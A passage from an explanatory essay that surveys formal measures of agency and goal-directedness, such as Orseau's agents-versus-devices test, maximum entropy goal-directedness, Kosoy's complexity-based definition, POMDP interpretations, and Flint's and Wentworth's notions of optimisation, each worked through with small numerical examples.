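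The triangle that changed goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without this allowance, the agent explanation's loss rises to 92.1 and the device explanation fits better. For the triangle that moved randomly, the formula gives a 92% probability that it was a device, but both explanations predict its moves poorly. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have given a loss of 138.6, lower than either explanation's.

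The verdict also depends heavily on which agents and devices the observer considers. Suppose the triangle is already moving right along an empty corridor, with one balloon at the far end and the other three behind it, and it takes ten more steps to the right. If it is an agent, it has a one in four chance of wanting that balloon, and averaging over ε multiplies this by 1/11, so the probability of its moves is about 1/44. If it is a device, it is in the same situation at every step, and the paper's formula gives a probability of 6/(11 × 12 × 13), or 1/286. The odds are therefore 6.5 to 1 that it is an agent, and after 100 steps they are more than 400 to 1.

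A puck sliding on ice would move in this way. The observer classifies it as an agent because there are only four goals to consider, whereas a device's behaviour in each situation has to be learned from scratch. An observer who knew that things often keep moving in a straight line would classify it as a device. Orseau and colleagues intend the result to depend on the observer's background knowledge, since they set out to calculate a subjective probability.

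They also considered an observer with no such limits, who counts every computer program as a possible device and gives shorter programs more weight (2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits). This creates a different problem, because some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so the devices include imitations of all the agents. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the length of the planner, which is a fixed number of bits. However long a system behaves like an agent, the odds that it is one can never rise above a fixed limit.

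Penalizing devices for computing time as well as length puts a large penalty on any device that imitates a planner. But this framework doesn't penalize agents for planning time, so if every device can also be described as an agent with a suitable utility function, everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function. This seems rather arbitrary, and their experiments don't test it.

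### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares a goal-based prediction with random guessing and does not involve devices. MEG measures goal-directedness by degree, unlike the yes-or-no test in *Discovering Agents*.

The measure needs a model of how a system with a given utility function would behave. Incompetent agents can have goals too, so the model shouldn't assume optimal behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, and choose the policy with the highest entropy among those that reach it. Entropy here is the average uncertainty about the action given what the system observes. The chosen policy represents a system that pursues the goal with a certain competence and does nothing else on purpose. A less random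 policy at the same level would include habits that the goal doesn't explain.

The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ],

where π′ ranges over these maximum-entropy policies, D is a decision, n is the number of actions available and the sum runs over all the decisions. In words, you find the level of competence that best predicts what the system does, and measure how much better this prediction is than giving every action the same probability.

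In the paper's main example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a single decision, the maximum-entropy policies have the form

π′(d | s) ∝ exp(β × E[U | d, s]),

where s is the position of the cheese and β expresses how competent the mouse is. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. The best prediction uses β = ln 2. Moving towards the cheese then has a weight of 2 and moving away has a weight of ½, which gives a probability of 2/2.5 = 0.8. In bits, the score is

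0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ ½ = −0.722 + 1 = 0.278.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit. (The paper uses natural logarithms, so its figures are 0.19 and 0.69.)

Using maximum-entropy policies keeps the measure from counting predictability that has nothing to do with the goal. Suppose a mouse always gets the cheese when it is on the right, but goes the wrong way 40% of the time when it is on the left. The mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time overall. Someone who knew about its bias to the right could predict its moves better than chance by 0.515 bits on average, but its score for wanting cheese is still 0.278 bits.

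MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties of the score, including that it stays the same if you multiply all the utilities by a nonzero number or add a constant to them. This matters because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. A simpler method would fix β at 1 and use the utility function directly. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, this method predicts a success rate of 88%. If you double the utilities, the prediction rises to 98%, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed even though its preferences haven't changed.

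The score is zero for a policy that chooses uniformly at random. It reaches its maximum, log n summed over all the decisions, when the policy is the only optimal one. The maximum therefore grows with the number of decisions, from 1 bit for a single two-way choice to 100 bits for a hundred of them. A policy that is the only worst one also gets the maximum, which is why the mouse that flees cheese scores so well. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal and not acting at random, and a longer task gives more opportunity to collect it.

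A system also scores zero for any utility function that its decisions can't affect. If the cheese is behind glass, the mouse can't get it whatever it does. Every policy then has the same expected utility, and the most random policy with that utility is the uniform one, which by definition predicts no better than guessing. Even if the mouse runs up to the glass every time, it isn't goal-directed with respect to getting the cheese, although it could score highly for being near it.

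Another theorem uses screening off, in a different place from the criterion. Suppose that an intermediate state S screens off a system's decisions D from a later outcome T. Then the system is at least as goal-directed towards S as it is towards T:

if D and T are independent given S, MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D).

The proof gives each value of S a utility equal to the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it. Any policy then scores the same on both utilities, so any prediction you can make from a goal about T also follows from a goal about S. To tell whether someone is trying to have bread for breakfast tomorrow, it may be enough to look in their shopping bag tonight. In the screening-off criterion, by contrast, the state comes between the action and an earlier goal.

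### Searching for the goal

The subscripts T and S in the theorem stand for sets of target variables. When you don't know a system's utility function, you can take the highest score over every utility function that depends only on the targets. If the mouse's target is "gets the cheese", there are only three cases to try: it prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care. Every other utility function is one of these on a different scale.

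MacDermott and colleagues note that when a system takes instructions, the targets have to include the instruction. The delivery robots described earlier travel to a library or a station according to a switch. Each robot visits both places equally often, so no utility function that depends on the destination alone predicts its routes, and the score is zero. If the targets include the switch, the utility function can give 1 when the destination matches the switch. A perfectly competent but otherwise random robot would then split its trips evenly between the two routes to the right place. This predicts each route the real robot takes with probability ½ instead of ¼, so the score is 1 bit.

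All the robots whose switch reliably selects the destination get this score, including the one with a second switch for the kind of route. In this example, the score always equals I(G;S), the quantity in the second part of the screening-off criterion. It doesn't depend on I(A;G|S), the quantity in the first part, which is 1 bit for the robot with two switches and zero for the others. MEG measures how far the goal accounts for what the robot achieves, and a robot that also uses its instructions to decide other things doesn't score lower.

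In more complicated settings, a computer has to search for the best prediction. When the utility function is known, the algorithm starts with some value of β, computes the maximum-entropy policy and compares the utility it achieves with the real system's. If the real system achieves more, the algorithm raises β, and if it achieves less, the algorithm lowers β. This search has only one peak, so it can't get stuck. When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network and β together. This search can get stuck on an answer that isn't the best one, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

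The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which the player starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and on 30% of moves the wind pushes the player one square further up. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

In the first experiment, the player chose a fraction ε of its moves at random and the rest optimally. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the score for the game's real reward fell from 2.4 almost to zero, and the highest score that the algorithm found for any utility function fell from 26.1 to about 0.1. These low scores match the intuition that a player who moves almost at random doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal.

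The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is striking because the player was pursuing the game's reward nine times out of ten. In the second experiment, a fully optimal player scored 37.8 for that reward, so a few random moves apparently remove nearly all of the score. This is probably because the maximum-entropy model treats mistakes as rarer the more reward they lose, whereas this player was as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a move. The players in *Agents and Devices* make mistakes in the same indiscriminate way. How goal-directed an error-prone system appears can therefore depend on what kind of mistakes the observer expects.

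The second experiment kept the player optimal but made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it.

| Size of the goal, in squares | Score for the real reward | Best score found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the real reward falls as the task gets easier. It does fall overall, but it rises slightly at the end. When many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of trying. The best score found for any utility function stayed high because the player always went to the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those. In the first row, this score is lower than the score for the real reward, a sign that the search stopped short of the best answer.

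Comparing a system only with random guessing has a more serious drawback. If we treat the direction in which a stone rolls on a hillside as a decision with four options, the utility function "lower is better" predicts it perfectly, because the stone always goes downhill. No other policy does as well, so the stone gets the full 2 bits. Dennett would answer that the intentional stance adds nothing here, because we can already predict the stone from physics, just as we can already predict the lectern from common sense. MEG has no term for what the observer could predict without the intentional stance. You can avoid the result by not treating the stone's direction as a decision, but that assumes an answer to part of the original question.

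### How special the behaviour is

Two other measures look at how a policy compares with all the policies that the system might have had. Xu and Rivera imagine two ways of drawing a policy from a hat. You can pick one completely at random, or you can pick a reward function at random and use a policy that is optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is

G(π) = P(π | drawn by way of a reward function) / P(π | drawn directly).

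If a policy appears once in 50 draws of the first kind and once in 1,000 of the second, its score is 20. A policy scores highly if it would be a good choice for many different goals. One variant uses only "sparse" reward functions, which give rewards in just a few states, because these require an agent to look further ahead.

The two probabilities are very hard to calculate, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess how a policy was drawn. If the classifier gives a probability p that the policy came from a reward function, and the two kinds of draw are equally common, then G = p/(1 − p). They tried this on 10,000 small random worlds with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed permanently in one state. Policies drawn through a reward function did this less often, and passed through states that gave them access to more of the world.

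They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring its predictions on every token (a word or piece of a word) or on only one or ten random tokens. A classifier given the model's internal activity could distinguish these versions, even on a different set of problems. This shows that the training method has a detectable effect on internal activity, but not that models scored on fewer tokens are more goal-directed. That claim depends on an analogy between sparse training signals and sparse rewards.

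Xu and Rivera describe their tests in a taxi-driving game as inconclusive. In one, they changed 70 to 80 of a trained driver's actions so that it got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the altered driver about as highly as the original.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, offers a definition that deals directly with contrived goals. In one version, the score of a policy is

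max over U of [ −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by U) − K(U) ],

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility function U. The first term is large if the policy achieves something that few policies achieve, and the second is large if that achievement takes a long time to specify.

Suppose a maze has 20 junctions with two exits each, and only one sequence of turns leads out. A policy that turns at random gets out about once in a million attempts, so getting out counts for 20 bits. If "get out of the maze" takes 8 bits to specify, the score is 20 − 8 = 12 bits. Now suppose a walker makes 20 arbitrary turns and ends up nowhere in particular. You can invent a utility function that rewards exactly those turns, and it is just as hard to satisfy by chance. But specifying it means listing the turns, which takes about 20 bits, so the score is about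 zero. The twitching creature scores about zero for the same reason.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), in which Kosoy sets out this programme of research, prefers a version that replaces the first term. Xu and Rivera give its formula as

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum runs over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π. M is a programming language, and determines which worlds the agent considers simple and therefore likely. The pair (U, M) thus plays the part of desires and beliefs. A policy scores highly if even the shortest program that could match its success is much longer than the description of what it wants and expects.

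This version handles the stone better than MEG does. "Always go downhill" is a very short program, so it can't score high whatever it achieves. In general, a policy can't score much more than the length of the shortest program that produces it, and Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that considers every computable world and always makes the best choice, is at the other extreme. No program can compute what AIXI does, and its score is infinite.

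The same limit gives simple planners low scores. A program that plays chess by searching through every possible continuation needs only a few pages of code, so its score is low however well it plays. Kosoy has also proposed a version that takes computing time and memory into account, so a short program could score higher if it does a lot of computation.

Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann, Kosoy believes that behaviour alone can identify a utility function if the behaviour is agentic enough and contrived goals are penalised for their complexity. She conjectured that two utility functions with the same ideal policy must be equivalent in a certain sense, but later added that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Even a correct version would assume that the system is trying to do well by its utility function, which is where the contrary planner differs from the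 sensible one.

### A lookup table in place of a planner

None of these measures requires looking inside the system. Suppose a robot has to reach a library from any of 100 junctions in a town where any of 20 streets may be closed. It stores the name of its destination in a register. At each junction it checks which streets are closed, searches its map for the shortest open route and takes the first step.

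An engineer runs this planner for every junction and every combination of closures and records each move in a list. The list has 100 × 2²⁰ entries, or about 105 million. She then builds a second robot that contains only this list. At each junction, it looks up its situation and makes the recorded move. It has no map and never compares routes, but it always makes the same move as the planner.

The second robot gets the same score as the first on MEG, Orseau and colleagues' formula and Kosoy's definition, because all three depend only on how the system acts in each situation. Dennett would also treat the two robots alike. The description "It is going to the library by the shortest open route", together with a street map, is enough to predict all 105 million entries, and for Dennett a compact description like this makes a pattern real. AlphaGo's policy network is a similar practical example,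 since it plays to win without looking ahead.

The screening-off criterion treats the robots differently. For the planner, you can let G be the register and toss a coin to set it to the library or the station. The robot's destination then shows what the register contained, so I(G;S) is 1 bit, I(A;G|S) is 0 and the planner passes. The table has no register, so to make that robot go to the station, you have to rewrite every entry where the two destinations call for different moves.

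This robot would pass if you installed a second table for the station and a switch between the two, but you would have added the goal variable yourself, and the original robot worked without it. You could also treat the whole list as G, since its contents can change while the mechanism that reads it stays the same. Whether the robot passes then depends on which lists you count as possible. If two of them lead to the library by different streets, you can learn more about the route from the list even when you already know the destination, so the robot fails.

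This seems to favour the intentional stance. Someone who meets the second robot in the street should predict that it is going to the library, and it would be strange if a definition of goal-directedness left this case undecided. One reply is that the engineer's planner had the goal and the table only stores the results, much as Kenton and colleagues attribute a thermostat's goal partly to its designers.

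The two robots would also behave differently if the town opened a new street. The planner would need only an updated map, but the table would fail, just as the boat machine's four-entry list would fail under a third wiring. A score based on ordinary trips can't reveal this difference in advance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a system's internal workings might identify its goals more reliably, though in 2024 they thought methods for doing this with neural networks were still at an early stage.

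Examining the robots' internals can also support predictions that their past behaviour can't. Someone who has found the planner's register can predict that changing its contents to "station" will send the robot to the station from anywhere in town. They would have no reason to expect this if they had only watched the robots travel to the library, however many trips they had seen.

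## When a machine can consistently be read as having beliefs and a goal

The measures in the last section are based on how well a goal predicts what a system does. A related group of researchers asks which beliefs and goals you could attribute to a machine without contradiction, given how it works. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, offer this as an alternative to comparing the predictions of Dennett's stances. They assume you already know how the machine works physically, which they admit is a strong assumption. You then check whether you can interpret its physical states in a way that makes its belief updates and decisions correct.

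### A counter that weighs evidence

The simplest version leaves out goals. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, consider a machine whose state changes, possibly at random, whenever it receives an input. To interpret it as a reasoner, you choose a hidden variable for it to have beliefs about, a model of how that variable produces the inputs, and a map ψ from each state of the machine to a probability distribution over the hidden variable. The interpretation is consistent if these distributions change as Bayes' rule requires. If the hidden variable is fixed and an input x takes the machine from state y to state y′, this means

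ψ(h|y′) = ψ(h|y) P(x|h) / P(x|y),

where P(x|h) is the model's probability for the input if hypothesis h is true, and P(x|y) is the average of these probabilities, weighted by ψ(h|y).

One of the paper's examples is a counter that adds 1 for one kind of input and subtracts 1 for the other. Call the inputs heads and tails, and the count k. You can interpret the counter as working out which of two coins is producing its inputs, one that lands heads three times in four or one that does so one time in four. When the count is k, the probability of the heads-biased coin is

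3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ),

which is 1/2 at zero, 3/4 at one and 9/10 at two. To check this, start at one and toss another head. Bayes' rule gives the two coins weights of 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 and 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the heads-biased coin now has a probability of 9/10, as the formula says. A tail then brings the count back to one and the probability back to 3/4.

The counter's inputs could come from a library door instead of a coin, with 1 added when someone enters and 1 subtracted when someone leaves. The interpretation would still be consistent, although the beliefs it assigns to the counter would be about a coin that doesn't exist. Virgo and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a system that reasons correctly in one environment may end up in another where the same inferences are wrong.

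The same counter has many other consistent interpretations. If the two coins land heads 90% and 10% of the time, you only have to replace 3 with 9 in the formula. You can't determine which interpretation is right from the counter's workings, but Virgo and colleagues suggest that you might from its designer's intentions or, for an organism, from its history of selection.

Consistency does rule out some interpretations. For example, the counter can't be interpreted as estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias. Someone who starts with no idea of the bias and sees one head and one tail has learned that the coin doesn't have heads on both sides, but the counter is back at zero, where it started. A machine that counts heads and tails separately can be interpreted this way. It also has the two-coin interpretation, because the two counts determine their difference.

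The requirement can also be too strict for real machines. If a counter can't go above 99, the two-coin interpretation fails, because another head at 99 should strengthen the belief but doesn't change the state. Randomness can rule out even more interpretations. Virgo and colleagues show that if a machine with discrete states has some chance of going from any state to any other on every input, all its states must stand for the same belief. Bayes' rule allows only one new belief for a given old belief and input, so every state that might come next has to share it. This holds however small the chances are, just as the slightest wind made the archer fail the screening-off criterion. Virgo and colleagues expect that one could write similar conditions for approximate reasoning.

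Their definition allows the machine to go into any state after an input that has zero probability under its supposed beliefs, because Bayes' rule doesn't define an updated belief in that case.

### Adding a goal

To include goals, Biehl and Virgo use partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In a POMDP, an agent takes actions that can affect a hidden state, receives signals that carry some information about that state, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. A machine can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if its states stand for consistently updated beliefs about the hidden state and it always takes the best action given those beliefs. The machine never observes the reward, and both the reward and the hidden state may exist only in the interpretation.

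Suppose the counter also has a light that comes on when k is 2 or more, to announce that the coin is heads-biased. One interpretation is that the machine starts with even odds and treats a false announcement as five times as bad as a missed one. It should then wait until the odds in favour of the heads-biased coin are better than 5 to 1. They are 3 to 1 at k = 1 and 9 to 1 at k = 2, so the light should come on at 2. Another interpretation is that the machine treats the two mistakes as equally bad but starts with odds of 5 to 1 against the heads-biased coin. The odds in favour are then 3 to 5 at k = 1 and 9 to 5 at k = 2, so the light should again come on at 2. Both interpretations are consistent, so the machine's workings don't determine its starting odds or how it weighs the two mistakes.

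In Biehl and Virgo's example, the actions affect the hidden state. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of one of two hidden states, and the machine changes its action when the number crosses 0.1188. Biehl and Virgo consider only the finished machine in their definition, whereas Kenton and colleagues also consider the process that created it.

### From the policy to the problems it solves

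McGregor, timorl and Virgo's *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) and their less technical *Formalising the intentional stance 1* consider only a system's outward behaviour. They represent the system as a transducer, a process that produces a random output from some distribution, receives an input, and then becomes another transducer, whose output distribution may differ. A transducer describes how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, but not what is inside the system. The planner and the lookup table in the last section are therefore the same transducer.

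They then connect the system to a second transducer, called a teleo-environment, which receives the system's actions and returns what its sensors detect. At each step the teleo-environment also produces a signal that means either "success" or "nothing", but the system doesn't receive this signal. The aim is for success to occur at least once. A policy π is optimal for a teleo-environment ε if

P(success at least once | π, ε) ≥ P(success at least once | π′, ε)

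for every other policy π′. If it is, you may interpret the system as believing that the world works like ε and as wanting success.

The archer in the wind passes this test, because no policy would hit the correct target more often than aiming at it. The test also allows for mistaken beliefs. The wasp that flies into a trap could be behaving optimally for a teleo-environment in which wasps that drink sugar water get home safely.

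McGregor and colleagues start with a policy and look for all the problems it solves, whereas an engineer usually starts with a problem and looks for a policy that solves it. They work in this direction because they imagine a theorist who finds an unfamiliar robot, built for an unknown purpose and possibly for a different environment. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, also starts from the policy, but it usually treats the environment as known. McGregor and colleagues let the environment and the goal vary together. As with the counter's light, you can't infer a system's goal from its choices unless you know its beliefs, or its beliefs unless you know its goal.

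Their first result is that every system has at least one interpretation, because every policy is optimal in the "doom" environment, where success never occurs and every policy therefore has a success probability of zero. A stricter requirement is that a policy be the only optimal one in some teleo-environment. Every deterministic policy, meaning one that never acts at random, meets this requirement, and no other policy does.

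The test for a deterministic policy is built from the policy itself. At each step, the test environment provides a random sensor reading and a 3/4 chance of success. It continues as long as the system does what the policy would do, and after the first deviation it turns into the doom environment, where success is impossible. The policy is certain to succeed eventually. A system that deviates on its third action has only three chances of success, and all three fail with probability (1/4)³, or 1/64. The twitching creature from the first section is therefore the only optimal solution to the test built from its own policy.

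A policy that acts at random can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of other policies. Its probability of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well as the mixture. For example, the delivery robot that picks between the path and the road at random is optimal for reaching the library, but so is a robot that always takes the path.

McGregor and colleagues conclude that no feature of optimal behaviour would let an observer distinguish agents from other systems, and they question whether Orseau and colleagues' approach can work in principle. Orseau and colleagues get definite answers in their experiments by considering only four possible goals, whereas the theorem doesn't restrict the goals in this way.

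The second main result is a rule for updating these interpretations over time. If a system is optimal for a teleo-environment now, it will still be optimal at the next step for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update uses Bayes' rule to condition on the system's action, what it sensed, and the assumption that success did not occur, even if it did. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering".

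In their example, an agent's first step has a 90% chance of succeeding and leading to a place X. Otherwise, it fails and leads to a place Y. The agent can't tell X from Y. In X, only action A would bring a second success, and in Y, only action B would bring a first. A second success is worth nothing, so choosing A leaves the overall chance of success at 90%, while choosing B raises it to 100% if B is sure to work in Y. The best agent therefore behaves as if it were certain to be in Y, even though it is probably in X.

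You can also describe this agent as updating its beliefs in the ordinary way if you use a different teleo-environment, in which success can occur only once. The agent then believes it is probably in X but has nothing to gain there, so it still chooses B. The two interpretations give the agent different beliefs but predict the same behaviour.

Both results can fail for agents with limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle from decision theory about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. The driver wants to leave at the second exit, but has no memory, so can't tell whether they have already passed one. If the driver continues past each exit with probability p, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at every exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver without memory, and it isn't deterministic.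 But this interpretation doesn't update properly, because once the driver has passed the first exit, the best policy is to leave at the next one for certain, and the driver still tosses a coin.

### An observer with a memory

The accounts so far require you to know how a machine would respond to inputs it may never receive. *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness* (Biehl and Polani, 2015) instead considers an observer that has its own memory and sees only one sequence of events. An apparent action occurs if the observer sees the same thing twice, with its memory in the same state both times, and something different follows. The observer then suspects a hidden mechanism. Biehl and Polani measure how much apparent action there is by the average uncertainty about the next observation, given the present observation and the state of memory.

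For example, suppose the observer sees the sequence A, B, A, C repeated. Without a memory, the observer can't predict whether B or C will follow an A, and the measure is 0.5 bits. An observer who remembers the previous observation can always predict the next one, so the measure drops to zero.

Apparent goal-directedness is how much a standard compression program can shorten the record of what the observer saw. The idea is that pursuing a goal leaves a pattern in the record, which makes it compressible. Biehl and Polani require both apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness. A particle jostled by the molecules of a liquid shows apparent actions but almost no pattern. A thrown ball follows a very regular path but shows no apparent actions, because an observer who remembers its previous position can predict the next one. A thief trying different combinations on a safe has both properties,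 because each attempt is unpredictable but the thief never repeats a combination.

Counting every pattern as a sign of a goal seems too broad, though. Like the thief, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is both unpredictable and compressible. Each toss has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and a long record of tosses can be compressed to about half its length. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017), Biehl and Polani defined actions that no observer inside the system could predict. They noted that some random events would also count as actions, and hoped that a definition of goal-directedness would help exclude them, but said they did not yet have one.

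### Doorstops and detectives

The main objection to consistent interpretations is that they are too easy to find. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem using the example of a doorstop in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. The paper revises Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". It defines a good regulator as a machine that, from suitable starting states, can keep itself and its surroundings within some set of acceptable states indefinitely. Virgo and colleagues prove that you can always interpret such a machine as having beliefs about its surroundings, updating them correctly, and acting so that it always believes its goal is met.

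Here a belief is a set of possibilities without probabilities. To construct the interpretation, you choose a set of acceptable pairs of machine state and environment state that the machine and environment never leave once they are in it. Each machine state then stands for the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in this set. These beliefs are always true if the machine and environment start in the set.

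A doorstop has only one state, so it always "believes" the same thing, that the door is somewhere in the range where the doorstop works. Virgo and colleagues accept that this interpretation exists but call it trivial, and say that taking it seriously isn't necessarily a good idea. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, who succeeds through a complicated exchange with the surroundings and whose beliefs change with every clue and witness. Most systems of interest are somewhere between the two, but the paper doesn't offer a way to measure where.

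Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, define triviality precisely for a different notion of model, in which one system models another by being a simplified version of it. The model is trivial if the system it models consists of the model itself and a remainder that don't affect each other, since studying the model then tells you nothing about the remainder. They also show that the internal models of control theory correspond to a limited kind of Bayesian reasoning, in which beliefs change over time but not in response to observations, as when someone tracks the tide with a clock without looking at the sea.

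*Formalising the intentional stance 1* counts having many interpretations as a strength, because taking the intentional stance is a choice and there can be several ways to take it. But it acknowledges that its framework can't determine which interpretation is better. It questions whether anyone would usefully explain a real agent by saying that the agent believes it must act exactly as it does or fail, and suggests that the answer may lie in limits on what agents can compute.

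A complexity penalty, like the one in Kosoy's definition, would be another way to choose. The test environment for a policy has to contain a full copy of that policy, so its description generally can't be shorter than that of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. But the goal of reaching the library by the shortest open route takes far less space to describe than the lookup table it explains.

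Virgo and colleagues also mention scoring interpretations numerically, and a biological approach that treats an organism's maintenance of itself as more fundamental than other goals. They suggest that one might formalise this approach by counting every state in which the system still exists as acceptable. This alone wouldn't exclude the doorstop, which continues to exist without doing anything.

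## Steering the world without a goal variable

A doorstop counts as a good regulator because it only has to stay within an acceptable set of states. A stricter test would require a system to get into such a set from outside. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* describes optimisation as pushing the world into a small set of states from any of a large number, and points to formal versions by the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Alex Flint. Yudkowsky's version measures how unlikely it is that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would arise spontaneously, so you need to know which outcomes the agent prefers. Flint's version doesn't use preferences or require you to say which part of the world is the agent.

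### Flint's optimising systems

Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if disturbed on the way. A configuration is an arrangement of the whole system, including whatever brings about the change. When people build a house, for example, the system consists of the builders, their tools and the bricks. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it the next day.

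A ball in a valley meets the definition. The basin is the whole valley and the target is the bottom, and a ball pushed off course still gets there. Flint accepts this as a weak case of optimisation. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball, but a robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over, so the ball and the robot together optimise more strongly than the ball alone. On this view, the marble in the bowl and the shopper who finds the road closed differ in how many kinds of disturbance they can recover from, with no sharp line between them.

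Flint's example of a system that most people wouldn't call an agent is a tree growing in a sealed region 100 metres across. The basin contains every arrangement of the atoms that includes a living tree or a viable seed, and the target set contains those in which the tree has reached full size. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape but doesn't stop it growing to full size. Even if you cut through the base of the trunk, the tree can sprout again.

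Flint doesn't call the tree an agent either. In a goal-directed agent, the part that steers is separate from what it steers, as a robot is separate from the vase it is moving. A tree has no such division. Its DNA can't be singled out as the part that steers, because every cell has its own copy, so altering one copy hardly affects the tree's growth, and because DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Flint compares asking which part of the tree does the optimising to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

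A short program that finds the square root of 2 is another of Flint's optimising systems. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

From 1, the next guess is 1.004, and later guesses rise slowly to 1.414. If you overwrite the guess with 3 mid-run, the next one is 2.916, and later guesses fall slowly to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if you changed a variable like this. But the basin is limited. From −1 the program converges to the negative root, and from 30 its guesses grow without limit.

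Moving billiard balls are not an optimising system, because they come to rest in different places if you nudge one. A capped bottle of water was a problem for earlier definitions, since the cap confines the water to a small space but nobody thinks a bottle cap optimises anything. Flint's definition excludes the bottle because the water started in that space, and a drop placed outside won't go back in. It excludes the doorstop for the same reason.

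Some of the verdicts depend on which target you consider. Flint excludes a satellite because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a disturbance. But air resistance slowly brings down satellites in low orbits, so if the target is debris on the ground, the same satellite is an optimising system with a large basin of attraction. Flint also agrees that a black hole pulling in a galaxy would qualify. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page, accepts such simple systems as optimisers but says that agents are the more interesting class, which still leaves agents to be defined.

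You also have to choose how finely to describe the configurations. By the second law of thermodynamics, a sealed region doesn't go from many microscopic arrangements to few. A growing tree gives off heat, and the molecules of warm air can move in an enormous number of ways. The target set is small only if you describe the region by the size and shape of the tree and ignore most of the motion of the air molecules.

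### Influence on distant things

In *Optimization at a Distance*, the agent foundations researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) looks for a restriction on targets that would exclude trivial ones. For example, if you draw a boundary around a rock and call everything that passes out through it the rock's actions, you can say that the rock wants to do whatever it does. Wentworth proposes considering only systems that optimise things far away from themselves.

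Distance here means how many layers of variables separate two parts of a causal graph. Someone planning a party acts long before it takes place, and the states of the world in between can serve as the layers. Information gets lost from one layer to the next, and usually only a small summary survives. Wentworth proposes to count only what is in this summary as a system's actions and observations. The hairs on the planner's arms constantly bump into air molecules, but these collisions don't affect the party, except perhaps through the temperature of the air. The exact boundary of the agent also matters less. You can treat a driver as the agent, or the driver and the car together, because the summary of their distant effects is much the same.

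One objection is that any goal about a distant outcome X can be rewritten as a goal about the action A, using the utility function

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)].

This gives each action the average utility of what it leads to. Wentworth replies that the rewriting doesn't generally work in reverse. For example, a creature might "prefer" twitching its left leg to its right, but if both twitches have the same effect on the rest of the world, no preference about distant outcomes corresponds to this. The post doesn't prove that some systems optimise at a distance and others don't.

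The same idea makes the screening-off criterion harder to satisfy trivially. A state soon after the action often contains a record of it, and that record is enough to meet the first part of the criterion. The delivery robot with two switches passed when S included the mud on its wheels. A month later the mud has gone, but the book it delivered is still in the library. If S is the state of the town then, only the destination can be inferred from S, so I(A;G|S) is 1 bit and the robot fails. The robot with only a destination switch passes at both times.

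In a plain chain, moving S further into the future never makes the first part of the criterion easier to meet, because I(A;G|S) equals I(A;G) − I(G;S), and I(G;S) can only stay the same or fall as information is lost. But a later S doesn't always exclude the robot with two switches, which would pass again if it kept a permanent log of its routes and S included the log. S can also be too late. If nothing in the town shows a century later where the book went, I(G;S) is zero and even the simpler robot fails the second part.

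A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that agents don't always optimise distant things. A bacterium that swims towards a higher concentration of food seems to be an agent of sorts, but the chemicals it responds to are right next to it, and it eats as it goes. Wentworth replied that most agent-like things that persist, including bacteria and people, optimise their own future state, which is far in time from the present decision.

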